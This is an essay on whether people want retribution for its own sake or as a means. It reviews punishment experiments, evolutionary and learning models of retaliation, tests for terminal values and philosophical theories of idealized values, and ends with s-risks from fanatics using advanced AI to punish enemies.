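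Some students could then pay to take money from her, and 14 of 15 did. Others predicted how they would feel if they punished her, and a third group never heard that punishment was possible. A later study repeated this and added students who saw another player punish her. The table shows their average mood, where 7 is the best:

| | First study | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Could punish | 3.52 | 3.74 |
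| Predicted how punishing would feel | 4.53 | 4.43 |
| Saw another player punish | – | 4.33 |
| Never heard of punishment | 4.79 | 4.58 |

Students who could punish were in a worse mood than those who never had the chance, and in a worse mood than others had predicted they would be. They didn't realize this, and in the first study they thought they would have felt even worse if they hadn't been able to punish. Ten minutes later they still thought about the selfish player more than students who hadn't been told about punishment did, which may have kept them angry.

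The groups were small, with about 15 students each, and the measure of mood is questionable because it included feeling vengeful as part of a bad mood. The two main groups in the first study differed most in how vengeful they felt. The punishers also never heard back from the selfish player. Funk and colleagues found that people predicted their satisfaction accurately when they knew whether the offender would acknowledge the punishment.

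*Revenge is sweet* (Warren, 2021) describes experiments by Andreas Eder and colleagues in which people got something positive out of revenge but could also feel bad afterward. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, reports that in a follow-up, people seeking revenge felt even better when nobody was punished.

The students' disappointment afterwards is not evidence against the idea that they wanted the selfish player to suffer for its own sake. A person can want something to happen, such as the selfish player losing her money, and not enjoy it when it does. A man may want to know for its own sake whether his wife is having an affair, even if the truth makes him miserable.

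Disappointment would matter more if people punished to feel better, because their desire would then rest on a mistake. Carlsmith and his co-authors cite an experiment by Brad Bushman and colleagues that supports the idea that people punish for this reason. Angry people who believed that aggression relieves anger were usually more aggressive, but not when they thought they had taken a pill that would stop their mood from changing. But In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?* reports that participants in studies by Gollwitzer and Bushman punished a wrongdoer whether or not they expected it to improve their mood. Some people probably punish to relieve their anger, but that doesn't seem to be the only reason.

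In the 2008 studies, 98 people were also asked to imagine the game. They expected to feel about as good if another player punished the selfish player as if they did it themselves, which is more consistent with wanting to see her punished than with wanting credit or power.

### How much communication explains

The satisfaction studies show that people like an offender to understand, but they don't show what people would give up for that. *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!* measured this with a choice. One participant gave another at least 40 of 50 tedious tasks, although both would get the same pay. The overworked participant then learned that the other was due a surprise bonus of 1 dollar, and could leave it alone, cut it by 50 cents or cut it by 90, at no cost. The two extreme options were always silent: the other player received what was left without learning of any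 cut. Different groups of participants could send different messages with the 50-cent cut:

| Message sent with the 50-cent cut | No cut | 50-cent cut | 90-cent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 20% | 43% |
| Your bonus has been reduced | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| It has been reduced because you were unfair | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| Your partner reduced it because you were unfair | 32% | 34% | 34% |

When the smaller cut came with a reason, the share choosing the larger cut without one fell from 43 to 25 per cent. So perhaps two fifths of the harshest punishers cared more about giving a reason than about taking another 40 cents. Most of them weren't simply trying to improve the other player's behaviour, since participants' expectations about that explained only about 17 per cent of the effect of giving a reason. They weren't trying to hurt him more either, since they expected him to feel equally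 bad about a 50-cent cut with or without the reason.

The researchers conclude that there is very little evidence of a purely retributive motive. But they define retribution as wanting the offender to feel bad, and count a wish to take his money without his knowledge as a concern for fair distribution. A person who quietly takes away a selfish colleague's bonus because he doesn't deserve it would be giving him what he deserves, in the ordinary sense. In a hypothetical version, where people could combine any cut with any message, 23 per cent of those who took the whole dollar sent no message, one of them on the grounds that the other person didn't deserve an explanation.

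Even people who care about the message may not be satisfied with a message alone. In the hypothetical version, only 3 of 194 people left the bonus intact and sent a message with a reason. This is weak evidence, because the message would have sounded like a reward for unfairness. The other person would have read that he had received 1 dollar out of 1 dollar because he was unfair.

The communicative motive could therefore explain much of what looks like retribution in experiments where the offender finds out about the punishment. It could explain why people punish more openly than secretly, why they accept milder penalties that come with a reason, and why they are dissatisfied when the offender is unrepentant. This motive is also compatible with desert, since someone may believe that what a wrongdoer deserves is to recognize what he did, and want this for its own sake.

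Wanting the wrongdoer to understand can't explain punishment that he never notices. Bauer and Poama take experiments by Nadelhoffer and colleagues and by Crockett and colleagues as some evidence that many people, though not most, will still pay to punish in secret. Some of them may have wanted to express disapproval to the researchers, who saw every decision, or to themselves. Unless that was their reason, the people who secretly punished a deliberate wrong more than an identical choice by a computer apparently wanted the wrongdoer to lose something, whether or not he ever understood why.

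## Models of how a fixed desire to retaliate could evolve and be learned

Some of the men in the Zurich experiment paid to take money from a cheat who would never know about it. The desire to do this could have spread by natural selection, even though it looks wasteful, because it deterred people in ordinary life.

### When weighing the costs makes a victim easy to exploit

Suppose that a thief can steal 2 points from a victim, who can then retaliate. Retaliating costs her 1 point and costs him 5:

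| What happens | Thief | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0 | 0 |
| Theft without retaliation | +2 | −2 |
| Theft with retaliation | −3 | −3 |

After a theft, retaliating takes the victim from −2 to −3. If she decides each time by what leaves her better off, she will let every theft go, and a thief who knows this will keep stealing. If he knows that she will retaliate even when it leaves her worse off, he will leave her alone, and she will never have to retaliate. The economist Robert Frank made an influential version of this argument in 1988. It implies that an emotion such as anger can benefit people by committing them to an action they would otherwise decide against.

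A calculating victim has reason to retaliate if she expects to meet the thief many more times, because giving up 1 point now can save her 2 at every later meeting. That reason disappears if they both know they will meet exactly ten times. She gains nothing by retaliating at the tenth meeting, so the thief can safely steal then, whatever she did at the ninth. Retaliating at the ninth is therefore pointless too, and the same reasoning works back to the first. It doesn't apply to a victim who would gladly give up a point to see the thief suffer, because she will retaliate even at the tenth meeting.

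There is evidence that people benefit when others expect them to retaliate. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013), in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, compare two games in which one player divides a sum of money with another. The second player is offered about 28 per cent on average when he has to accept the division, and about 40 per cent when he can reject it and leave both with nothing. A player who cared only about money would never reject an offer, so the dividers apparently expect others to give up money to punish a mean offer.

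This protection depends on other people knowing about the desire. McCullough and colleagues note that someone who retaliates once may not do so again, so a thief has to infer whether she will. With the payoffs above, stealing is profitable on average if she retaliates less than 40 per cent of the time. The commitment argument gives no direct reason to punish in secret, so secret punishment would have to be a side effect of a desire that is useful when others know about it.

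### Thieves and victims who learn

A victim could also learn from experience whether to retaliate. Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment*, investigated why natural selection might fix her response instead of leaving it to learning. They combined evolutionary analysis, experiments and simulations of a game between a thief and a victim. MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman (2014), in *Flexible theft and resolute punishment*, had described an earlier version of the model, which works as follows:

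1. Simulated agents can steal and can punish theft.
2. They learn by trial and error. An agent becomes more likely to repeat an action that brought a reward and less likely to repeat one that brought a loss.
3. What an agent experiences as rewarding is partly inherited. For example, it may get an inner reward from punishing, in addition to any points it gains or loses.
4. Agents reproduce in proportion to their points alone. An inner reward can therefore spread only if the behaviour it encourages earns points.

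In the theft game above, a victim with no inner reward for retaliating experiences it as a loss of 1 and can learn to stop, so she is flexible. A victim with an inner reward of 3 loses the same point but experiences a net gain of 2, so she never learns to stop. She is rigid, even though she learns in the same way as the flexible victim. Similarly, a flexible thief can learn to stop stealing, while a rigid one enjoys stealing so much that he carries on whatever happens.

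When a flexible thief meets a flexible victim, each punished theft discourages him from stealing and her from retaliating. He loses 3 points overall, while she loses only 1 by retaliating, but her experience is more consistent. She loses a point immediately every time she retaliates, and the only benefit is that a later theft may not happen, which is hard to learn from. The thief loses points only when she retaliates. When she doesn't, he gains 2 points at once and becomes keener to steal again. If he keeps stealing, she can learn to stop retaliating.

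Suppose that they meet 50 times, that a flexible victim gives up after retaliating four times, and that a flexible thief gives up after six punished thefts. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how the model can favour a rigid victim:

| | Flexible victim | Rigid victim |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible thief | Thief +80, victim −104 | Thief −18, victim −18 |
| Rigid thief | Thief +80, victim −104 | Thief −150, victim −150 |

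A flexible thief does as well as a rigid one against flexible victims, and much better against rigid victims. Selection should therefore favour flexible thieves wherever some victims are rigid. Once most thieves are flexible, selection should favour rigid victims, who lose 18 points while flexible victims lose 104.

The result depends on who gives up first. Against a flexible victim who gives up only after retaliating six times, a flexible thief who gives up after four punished thefts would lose 12 points, while a rigid thief would gain 70. Selection could then favour rigid thieves, and victims who met them would do better to give up. Morris and colleagues likewise conclude that the outcome depends on how the two players learn. Flexibility helps an agent adapt to different opponents, but in a competitive game it can also lead to systematically bad choices.

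In the simulations by MacGlashan and colleagues, agents typically evolved a bias towards punishing thieves that was too strong to unlearn. They also evolved a weak bias against stealing, which they could quickly unlearn when they met someone who didn't punish. The bias against stealing makes sense in the illustration too, since a thief loses 18 points by testing a rigid victim and gains from testing only if enough victims are flexible.

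The same researchers had people play the game and found a similar pattern: thieves adapted their behavior, while victims persisted in punishing. This would fit with people finding punishment rewarding in itself. But victims may also persist because they reasonably hope that one more penalty will finally work, whereas a thief can see immediately whether stealing is worthwhile. Researchers could test this second explanation by telling victims that the thief is a program that will steal no matter what they do. Victims who were only trying to teach the thief should then stop punishing.

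### A weaker desire may be enough in a group

A victim who faces a thief alone can't rely on anyone else to punish the thief, but members of a group can share the work. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, simulated groups in which agents could cooperate or free ride, enjoying the benefits without contributing. Each agent inherited a probability of punishing free riders. Once punished, a free rider cooperated whenever its punisher was present, so punishers gained from changing its behaviour.

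In one run with groups of five, the probability of punishing rose from 10 per cent to about 20 per cent. A free rider facing four others then had a 59 per cent chance that at least one of them would punish him (1 − 0.8⁴). So a fairly weak tendency in each individual can produce a serious threat from the group. This fits the finding that many people in economic games never punish anyone.

Krasnow and colleagues' simulation shows that punishment can evolve because it benefits the individual punisher, without some groups having to outcompete others. But the agents in it couldn't punish cooperators. That restriction could matter a great deal, because in Rand and Nowak's simulations punishment stopped helping cooperation once everyone could punish anyone.

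### Revenge as an adaptation for deterrence

McCullough and colleagues argue that humans evolved a psychological system for revenge because retaliation deterred both the original wrongdoer and anyone who heard about it. They describe its purpose in terms of how much weight a person gives another's welfare relative to his own. A man who would make you lose 2 points to gain 1 for himself values your welfare at no more than half of his own. Revenge is supposed to make him more careful, whether or not he comes to care about you. Accidental harm is weak evidence of how he values you, which would explain why people respond more to intentional harm.

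This system could produce revenge that deters nobody, such as when someone acts aggressively towards a driver he will never meet again. If our ancestors usually met the same people repeatedly, they would have had little need to switch off their anger at strangers.

Some evidence shows that fear of retaliation restrains people. In a 1977 experiment by Diamond, male students received harsh criticism of an essay. A day later, they could give what they believed were electric shocks to their critic. Those who expected to swap places with him afterwards gave weaker shocks. Other evidence suggests that avengers respond to an audience. An argument between two men in the street is twice as likely to become violent when a third person is present, although this may also be because the third person provokes them or joins in.

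Retaliation can deter without having evolved to deter, so McCullough and colleagues look for features that a system for deterrence should have, such as sensitivity to intentions and observers. Sensitivity to intentions is weak evidence, because people who care about desert should also punish intentional harm more. Sensitivity to observers is better evidence, although it would also fit the signalling models. McCullough and colleagues also define revenge as harm that results from a system selected for deterrence, which makes it true by definition that revenge evolved to deter. The remaining question is whether the behaviour people ordinarily call revenge comes from such a system.

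They don't think the desire for revenge is completely fixed either. Retaliation can destroy a valuable relationship, so they propose that a second system inhibits revenge when the wrongdoer is worth keeping as a partner and seems unlikely to do more harm. People could then want retribution for its own sake and still forgive a brother for something they wouldn't forgive in a stranger.

### An older origin in fights over territory

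The philosopher Isaac Wiegman argues in *Payback without Bookkeeping* that this account makes the origin of revenge too complicated. He points out that most animals seem unable to tell intentional from accidental harm, so they can't be keeping track of how much others value them, yet many of them behave in ways that resemble revenge.

A male rat with a territory will attack an unfamiliar male that enters it, even if the resident has never fought before. If the intruder can't escape, he tries to protect his back, but the resident may keep attacking for almost an hour. Rats that have lost a fight tend to give way sooner in later ones, so the intruder has probably learned to give way before the attacks end. Wiegman infers that the attacks aren't well designed for deterrence.

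The experimenters had trapped the intruder in the resident's cage, which weakens that inference. "Attack until the stranger leaves" may still be a very good rule for deterring strangers who are free to leave. Wiegman accepts that evolved systems needn't be perfectly suited to their function and doesn't present the argument as decisive.

His alternative starts from the war of attrition, a model in which two animals compete for something and the one that persists longer wins. Suppose a territory is worth 10 points and the animals are equally matched. In the stable outcome, each animal varies how long it is prepared to fight. It wins half the time, gaining an average of 5 points per contest, but it also loses an average of 5 points through fighting, so on average it gains nothing. Both animals would do better to toss a coin, and ownership can serve the same purpose. If the newcomer always gives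 way to the owner, and each animal is the owner half the time, both gain an average of 5 points without a fight.

The convention survives only if owners are willing to fight newcomers who refuse to leave. If owners gave way, an animal that ignored ownership would win 10 points every time. If owners fight back, that animal still gets 10 points when it is the owner but averages zero when it is the newcomer. Its overall average is then 5, no better than that of animals that respect the convention. If owners first had to learn that fighting back was worthwhile, animals that ignored ownership could spread in the meantime. So in the model, selection favours owners who fight without checking whether fighting benefits them.

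Wiegman thinks that payback motives first evolved to enforce conventions about ownership, long before primates existed. On this account, retaliation evolved because it stopped rival strategies from spreading through the population, even though individual owners might never recover what they lost by fighting. Evolution may later have adapted the same motives to deter harm. Humans could also have learned to expect more of each other, so that a broken promise came to anger them as an intruder angers a rat.

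The model also produces punishment that is crudely proportionate to the wrong, because owners are prepared to fight harder for more valuable things. On average, the loss they are prepared to inflict on an intruder equals the value of what he is trying to take. Proportionate punishment could therefore have begun without any idea of what wrongdoers deserve.

### What the avenger would want

These accounts differ on what retaliation is for, but they make it plausible that natural selection made retaliation rewarding in itself. In both the learning model and the territorial model, retaliation works better if it doesn't depend on whether the last attempt brought a benefit.

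The models don't show that people inherit a desire to retaliate. The simulated victims learned by trial and error, but a person can retaliate because they understand that giving in will encourage a thief. Parents could also teach children a firm rule about standing up for themselves, and the rule would protect the children much as an inherited desire would.

Even if people find retaliation intrinsically rewarding, this may not amount to a desire for retribution. In the learning model, the reward comes from the act of punishing, so an agent might get nothing out of seeing a thief lose his money by accident or seeing someone else punish him. Wiegman calls payback motives spiteful, meaning that the avenger doesn't usually consider the benefits of payback, and says explicitly that the term doesn't imply she wants the other person to suffer.

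The models also can't show that the desire is good to have. Selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants on average, even if it does great harm in some cases. In the illustration, when a rigid victim meets a rigid thief, each loses 150 points. The advantage of being rigid also depends on meeting the same thief again or having a reputation that reaches him first. If every theft is by a new stranger who knows nothing about the victim, a rigid victim loses 3 points each time, while a flexible one who has learned not to retaliate loses 2.

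## Terminal value or heuristic: the tests and what idealization would change

Even if evolution or upbringing made people retaliate without regard to results, someone who punishes in secret may want the wrongdoer to suffer for its own sake, or she may be following a rule that she would drop if she saw it served no purpose. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson treat a desire as terminal unless the person wants the thing solely because she believes it will lead to something else she wants. Researchers can't observe such beliefs directly, so they have to look for signs of them in what people do.

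### Signs of a terminal value

One sign that people want something for its own sake is that they still want it when its supposed benefit is no longer worth having. Psychologists test this in animals through outcome devaluation. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then made the rats ill after eating the pellets. When the rats got the lever back, they pressed it less than rats that still liked the pellets, so they had been pressing it to get the food. Kant's island is a similar test for punishment. Once the islanders are about to scatter, nobody needs the island to be safe, so a person who still wants the last murderer executed must want something other than safety there.

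A habit can pass this test too. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned pellets 500 times by pressing a lever, rather than 100, kept pressing when they no longer wanted the food. It would be odd to conclude that they had come to value lever-pressing. People may form such habits less readily than rats, since Sanne de Wit and her colleagues reported in 2018 five failed attempts to produce them in people through long training.

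Another sign that people want something for its own sake is that an easier route to its benefit doesn't satisfy them. The psychologist Daniel Batson used this idea to test whether people who help others are only trying to relieve their own distress. In a 1981 experiment, 44 women watched a person called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. If they declined, some had to keep watching and others could leave. Among women who believed Elaine's values were very different from theirs, 64 per cent helped when they had to keep watching, but only 18 per cent when they could leave. Among those who believed she was like them, the figures were 82 and 91 per cent. Leaving was an easier way to escape distress, so the women who believed Elaine was like them seem to have wanted more than relief.

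Sober and Wilson pointed out that a woman who leaves still has her memories and her guilt. The experiment therefore rules out only the ulterior motives that leaving would have satisfied. Experiments with secret punishment have the same limitation, because they rule out deterrence as a motive but not a wish to think of oneself as someone who stands up to cheats.

*Crime and punishment*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, includes an informal version of this test. The opening post claims that most people would be upset if a criminal could enter prison on Friday and come out reformed on Sunday. If so, they want more from prison than reform. But a weekend in prison wouldn't frighten many other criminals, so people could still be upset because they want prison to deter crime. When people actually chose sentences, those who heard about effective treatment chose considerably shorter ones,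 though still longer than the treatment, which suggests that reform matters to them somewhat.

A desire that depends on a belief should also fade when the person discovers that the belief is false. David Hume wrote in 1739 that our passions yield to reason as soon as we see that we were mistaken about the means. But this test is informative only when the false belief is about the punishment's effects. A woman who wants a man fined for theft will usually stop wanting it when she learns that he is innocent. This is no evidence that she wanted the fine as a means, because she wanted a guilty man punished. People can also be slow to give up a belief after learning that it has no basis, so a desire that persists for a week after the correction may still depend on that belief.

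A habit that survives a single correction may still weaken after repeated failure. A rat that presses a lever a few hundred times without getting anything will usually stop, which psychologists call extinction. Someone who wants wrongdoers to suffer has no such reason to stop punishing, because each punishment gives her what she wants even if it deters nobody. But some habits are very resistant to extinction. In the 1950s, Richard Solomon and his colleagues taught dogs to jump a barrier to avoid a shock, and some kept jumping hundreds of times after the researchers had switched off the current. A dog that always jumps never finds out that it no longer needs to. Similarly, people in a town that punishes every thief may never learn how many thefts there would be if it didn't.

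The remaining sign is that a person endorses the desire after thinking about it. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to have that want, using the example of an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't. Endorsement is a fallible sign, because the addict may crave the drug for its own sake even though he disowns the craving, and people often endorse an instrumental desire because they think it is useful.

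### When a means becomes an end

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that a motive can start as a heuristic and become a terminal value, which would mean the two are not always rival explanations of the same behaviour. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for it years later, when he is rich and works in an office. A craftsman who learned to do careful work because his income depended on it may go on doing it when nobody would notice the difference. Allport called this functional autonomy because the motive no longer depends on the purpose it first served.

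The rule "Punish wrongdoers" could have become autonomous in this way. A child may learn it from parents who want to keep the peace, follow it for twenty years, and find as an adult that she wants wrongdoers to suffer whether or not it keeps the peace. Her desire began as a heuristic but is now a terminal value. Evidence that retribution started as a tool for deterrence therefore doesn't show that it is still one.

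Allport later distinguished two kinds of autonomous motives. Some merely persist, as routines and addictions do, while others become part of how a person sees herself. The sailor's longing is of the second kind if he thinks of himself as a sailor and would be sorry to lose the longing. This distinction is useful for punishment because two people may both keep following a rule that has lost its purpose, even though only one of them cares about the rule.

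Critics objected that supposedly autonomous motives may still depend on some reward that nobody has noticed. The craftsman may enjoy his own approval, and a punisher may enjoy looking strict. This objection is hard to refute, because an unnoticed reward is always possible. But if a punisher's only reward is satisfaction at seeing a thief get what he deserves, she must already care about that to be satisfied by it.

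### Three magistrates

Suppose three magistrates in a small town each fine thieves $3,000 for stealing $1,000. The fines prevent no thefts, because people don't hear about them until they are caught, and those who have paid one steal as often as before.

Vera thinks that thieves deserve to lose the money, and she wants them to get what they deserve. Rolf learned as a clerk that thieves pay 3,000 dollars, and he has applied the rule ever since without thinking about what it is for. Dina wants fewer thefts and falsely believes that the fines deter. An observer who saw only their judgments couldn't tell them apart. The table shows how each would behave under the tests:

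| Test | Vera | Rolf | Dina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is leaving the town for good tomorrow | Fines the last thief | Fines him from habit | Lets him go |
| A free alarm system will prevent all thefts | Keeps fining past thieves | Keeps fining them | Stops |
| Records show that the fines prevent nothing | Keeps fining | Keeps fining at first | Stops |
| She or he imposes hundreds more fines without effect | Keeps fining | May gradually stop | Has already stopped |
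| She or he has time to think about what the fines are for | Probably endorses them | Endorses or disowns them | Endorses prevention only |

The first three tests identify Dina but don't separate Vera from Rolf. Most experiments on retribution resemble those tests. The men in Zurich who paid for punishment that the trustee would never discover were not behaving like Dina, at least in those games, but they could have been like Vera or Rolf. The same is true of people who recommended punishment for a crime while admitting that none of the usual benefits applied.

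A different substitute might distinguish Vera from Rolf. Suppose another court has already fined the thief 3,000 dollars. Vera should be content, because he has lost what she thinks he deserves. Rolf follows a rule about what to do when a thief comes before him, so he may feel uneasy until he has imposed the fine himself. Few experiments have compared punishing someone with seeing someone else do it. In one study, people who imagined a game expected to feel about as good if another player punished a cheat as if they did it themselves. This fits Vera better, but they were predicting their feelings and had no real money at stake.

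Reflection divides people like Rolf into two groups. Some look at the records and realize that they only ever wanted safe shops. The rule was a means to that, and they are embarrassed to have kept using it. Others find that they don't much mind what the records show, because a thief who keeps his 3,000 dollars has got away with something. They have become like Vera, perhaps without noticing.

There is little evidence about how many real people fall into each group. Telling British participants to think carefully barely slowed them down. Bauer and Poama set out to test Michael Moore's claim that people accept deserved suffering on reflection, but their respondents spent an average of 5.3 minutes on the whole survey. In other research, a substantial minority took detection rates into account once they could compare cases side by side. Some of them may have been like the first Rolf, but others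 may have cared about deterrence all along without seeing how detection rates affected it.

Sober and Wilson doubted that experiments like Batson's could settle whether altruism is real, and offered an evolutionary argument instead. A parent who wants her child to be safe will protect it more reliably than one who only wants to relieve her own distress, because the second will fail the child whenever she feels calm. Selection should therefore favour the direct desire. The same argument would favour people like Vera over people like Dina, who stops retaliating whenever she doubts that it works. The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that an unshakeable belief would be just as reliable as a direct desire. Applied to punishment, his objection suggests that selection could have produced a Dina who keeps believing that retaliation works, whatever the records show. People defend the belief that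 executions deter with surprising stubbornness, which makes this more plausible.

### What idealization means

Idealized values are the values a person would have with better information and more reflection. Philosophers developed the idea to explain how people can be mistaken about what they want even if there are no facts about value to discover.

Richard Brandt proposed in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant facts. A desire so ingrained that no fact can weaken it therefore counts as rational, however the person acquired it.

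In 1986 Peter Railton suggested asking what a fully informed version of a person would want his actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who is dehydrated without knowing it and craves milk, which is hard for him to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The difference from Brandt matters for someone like Rolf, because a fully informed Rolf might feel no attachment to the rule and still want the actual Rolf to keep it for ordinary cases, if he knew that his less informed self would do worse by calculating.

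*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied the idea to humanity as a whole, proposing that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI should follow these wishes where they agree and leave options open where they diverge. It should also extrapolate them in the way people would want.

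One of Yudkowsky's examples is close to retribution. Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says he is doing it because Steve hurts other people and someone has to stop him, but this is a rationalization for his hatred of Steve. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes one day to be free of it. With less hatred, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated wishes don't include the killing.

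Fred's desire disappears because he disowns the hatred behind it, not because the procedure corrects his beliefs about Steve. If Fred had believed that Steve deserved to die and had been proud of wanting him dead, the same procedure might have left the desire in place.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (not the psychologist of the sentencing experiments) raised several objections to idealization in 2021, including that different procedures, or the same facts in a different order, may lead a person to different values. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this must decide whether her idealized self would read it. If she reads it, she will be glad she did, but that doesn't settle whether her idealized self would, since a brainwashed person may also be glad.

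Letting the person choose the procedure doesn't help much. Her present views about how to reflect may be confused or conflicting. If she relies on what her idealized self would choose, she first has to know how to idealize herself. Carlsmith allows that many procedures might lead to similar values, and that partial agreement might be enough for some purposes. But he doubts that idealization can settle what a person should value.

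The order in which someone learns the facts could easily affect their view of retribution, even if they end up with the same facts. Suppose Rolf has to learn vividly what theft does to shopkeepers and what prison does to thieves. If he first spends a month with a family whose shop has closed after a burglary, he may then see the prisoners as people who are getting what they deserve. If he visits the prison first, he may later hear the shopkeepers' anger as one more cause of suffering.

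### What would happen to the three desires

Philosophers disagree about what full idealization involves, but it is possible to see what several simpler procedures would do to the magistrates:

| Procedure | Vera | Rolf | Dina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting facts | Keeps her desire | Keeps the rule for now | Loses her desire to fine |
| Removing inconsistency | Keeps it, perhaps with limits | Gives up the rule or his view of its purpose | No further change |
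| Open-ended reflection | May keep it or lose it | Depends on whether he disowns the rule | Might come to value desert |

Correcting beliefs about consequences removes only Dina's desire for punishment, because Vera never thought the fines prevented anything and Rolf never considered whether they did. Dina still wants fewer thefts and will presumably look for something that works.

Facts about responsibility could affect Vera, however. *Crime and punishment* argues that the more psychology and neuroscience explain behaviour, the less we can blame people for it, and that societies should therefore write laws to deter instead. A commenter replies that this follows only for people who think free will is incompatible with determinism. If Vera is one of them, she might conclude that no thief could have acted otherwise, so none deserves a fine. She would then stop fining thieves, but she would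 still value desert.

Removing inconsistency affects Rolf most. Suppose someone asks him what the fines are for, and he says they prevent theft. He can't consistently hold that this is their only purpose, that they don't achieve it, and that he should go on imposing them. He could resolve the inconsistency either by giving up the rule or by admitting that he wants something besides prevention. Critics of retribution tend to assume he would give up the rule, while its defenders tend to assume he would revise his account of why he follows it.

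Vera may also have to adjust her views to make them consistent. If she sets higher fines when the money goes to the victim, as people did in some experiments, she will have to explain how who receives the money affects what the thief deserves. If she also wants to avoid pointless suffering, she will have to decide how much weight to give desert when the two conflict. She might still support the fines but no longer support long prison terms. She could therefore end up with a much weaker terminal desire for retribution than she started with.

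Open-ended reflection has no fixed result for any of them. Moore expects it to strengthen the belief in desert, and invites people to imagine having committed a terrible crime themselves. *Does suffering suffice?* describes him as arguing that anyone who had killed their girlfriend would rightly feel "guilty unto death" and would consider no suffering more than they deserved. Bauer and Poama mention a reply by the philosopher Victor Tadros, who thinks that guilty people suffer because they recognize that they have done wrong, without first concluding that they ought to suffer. If Tadros is right, imagining oneself as the culprit may show the value of understanding a wrong more than the value of punishing it.

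After Dina gives up the fines, she might meet a thief who boasts about his new car and find that she wants him to lose it. So it would be wrong to conclude that better information has permanently removed her desire for retribution.

### A tool mistaken for an end?

People who think that idealization would remove the desire for retribution can argue as follows. Anger at wrongdoers exists because it once protected people, whether through evolution or through the rules their societies taught them. Because it doesn't depend on calculation, people still feel it where it protects nobody. When people explain why they punish, many mention protection, which suggests that they care about protection. Once they understood how the desire came about and what harm it now does, they would treat it like a craving for sugar, which they might still feel but would no longer see any reason to satisfy.

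This argument is stronger against the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer than against the desire to see them suffer. If evolution would have given people the belief whether or not it was true, their having it is poor evidence for it. Bauer and Poama mention that the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested something similar about the belief that suffering is valuable in itself. Vera would have reason to worry if she thought she had perceived a fact about what thieves deserve, but if she simply wants them to suffer, she isn't making a claim that needs evidence.

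Defenders of retribution can reply that love for one's children has the same kind of origin. Parents love their children because ancestors who did so left more descendants. A mother who learns this doesn't love her son any less, and wouldn't see why she should. Adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes, and nobody tells them they are misapplying a rule. Yudkowsky argues more generally that there is a physical explanation of why people say they care about the things they do, and that the explanation "does not devalue" those things. A commenter on *Crime and punishment* says that people currently treat blame as a terminal value and that deterrence is only a consequence of it.

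The comparison with love shows that a desire's origins alone don't settle whether people would want to keep it. People can cherish an evolved desire, like love for their children, or be glad to lose it, like a craving for sugar. The difference is how they regard the desire once they understand it. By this test retribution is less secure than love, since hardly any parents wish they loved their children less, while many people have wished to be less vengeful. Love for a child also tends to fit with a person's other values, whereas retribution requires wanting someone to suffer, and people normally try to prevent suffering.

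On the other hand, people who wish to be less vengeful may only want to give up petty grudges. A man can regret how long he stayed angry with his brother and still be certain that a war criminal should die in prison. People also often consider their commitment to justice one of their better traits. Those who do would be more likely to refine their desire to punish than to disown it, keeping punishment proportionate and giving up hatred, as philosophers who distinguish retribution from revenge recommend.

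Researchers could make some progress by teaching people about the origins of retribution and seeing whether they change their minds. Half of the participants would read the case for treating retribution as an outdated tool, and the others would read the comparison with parental love. They would all then discuss the question for several weeks and decide whether to punish in secret, using real money. If both groups reached similar views, that would be some evidence that reflection leads in a particular direction. If each group adopted the view it had read about first, Joe Carlsmith's worry would be justified in this case.

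### Retribution and risks of extreme suffering

Researchers who study s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, have a practical reason to care whether retributive desires would survive reflection. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists malevolent or retributive agents who gain control of powerful technology as one possible source of such suffering.

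*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that terminal values matter more as technology improves, because fewer outcomes depend on accident and nature and more depend on what powerful people want. The essay considers ordinary retributive attitudes fairly limited, since most people want to punish only a few serious wrongdoers, and don't want the punishment to be extreme or permanent. Fanatics may drop both limits. They often believe that everyone who rejects their ideology is evil, and an advanced AI could let them easily punish their enemies indefinitely.

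The essay reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the inclusion criteria. The researchers asked whether people should create hell, if it didn't exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They counted only participants who agreed, answered "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this. Between 11 and 14 per cent met all three conditions in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

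The survey is weak evidence about what people would do. It was online, the questions were abstract, and many participants contradicted themselves, which is why the researchers required several consistent answers. It also doesn't show that the participants value just deserts, because unbearable pain that never ends is hard to reconcile with punishment in proportion to the wrong. Agreement with creating hell also correlated moderately with sadism (0.25) and with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). Some participants may have been expressing hatred, or simply how strongly they condemn evil.

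Many of these people might change their minds if they thought about it. Anyone who believes in proportion would have to explain how a finite crime can deserve infinite pain. But *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* argues that fanatics are least likely to reflect in this way, because fanatical ideologies forbid doubt and treat disagreement as evil. Similarly, the essay says that some malevolent people, such as sadists, dislike their own urges and would remove them if they could, while others approve of their urges and regard empathy as weakness.

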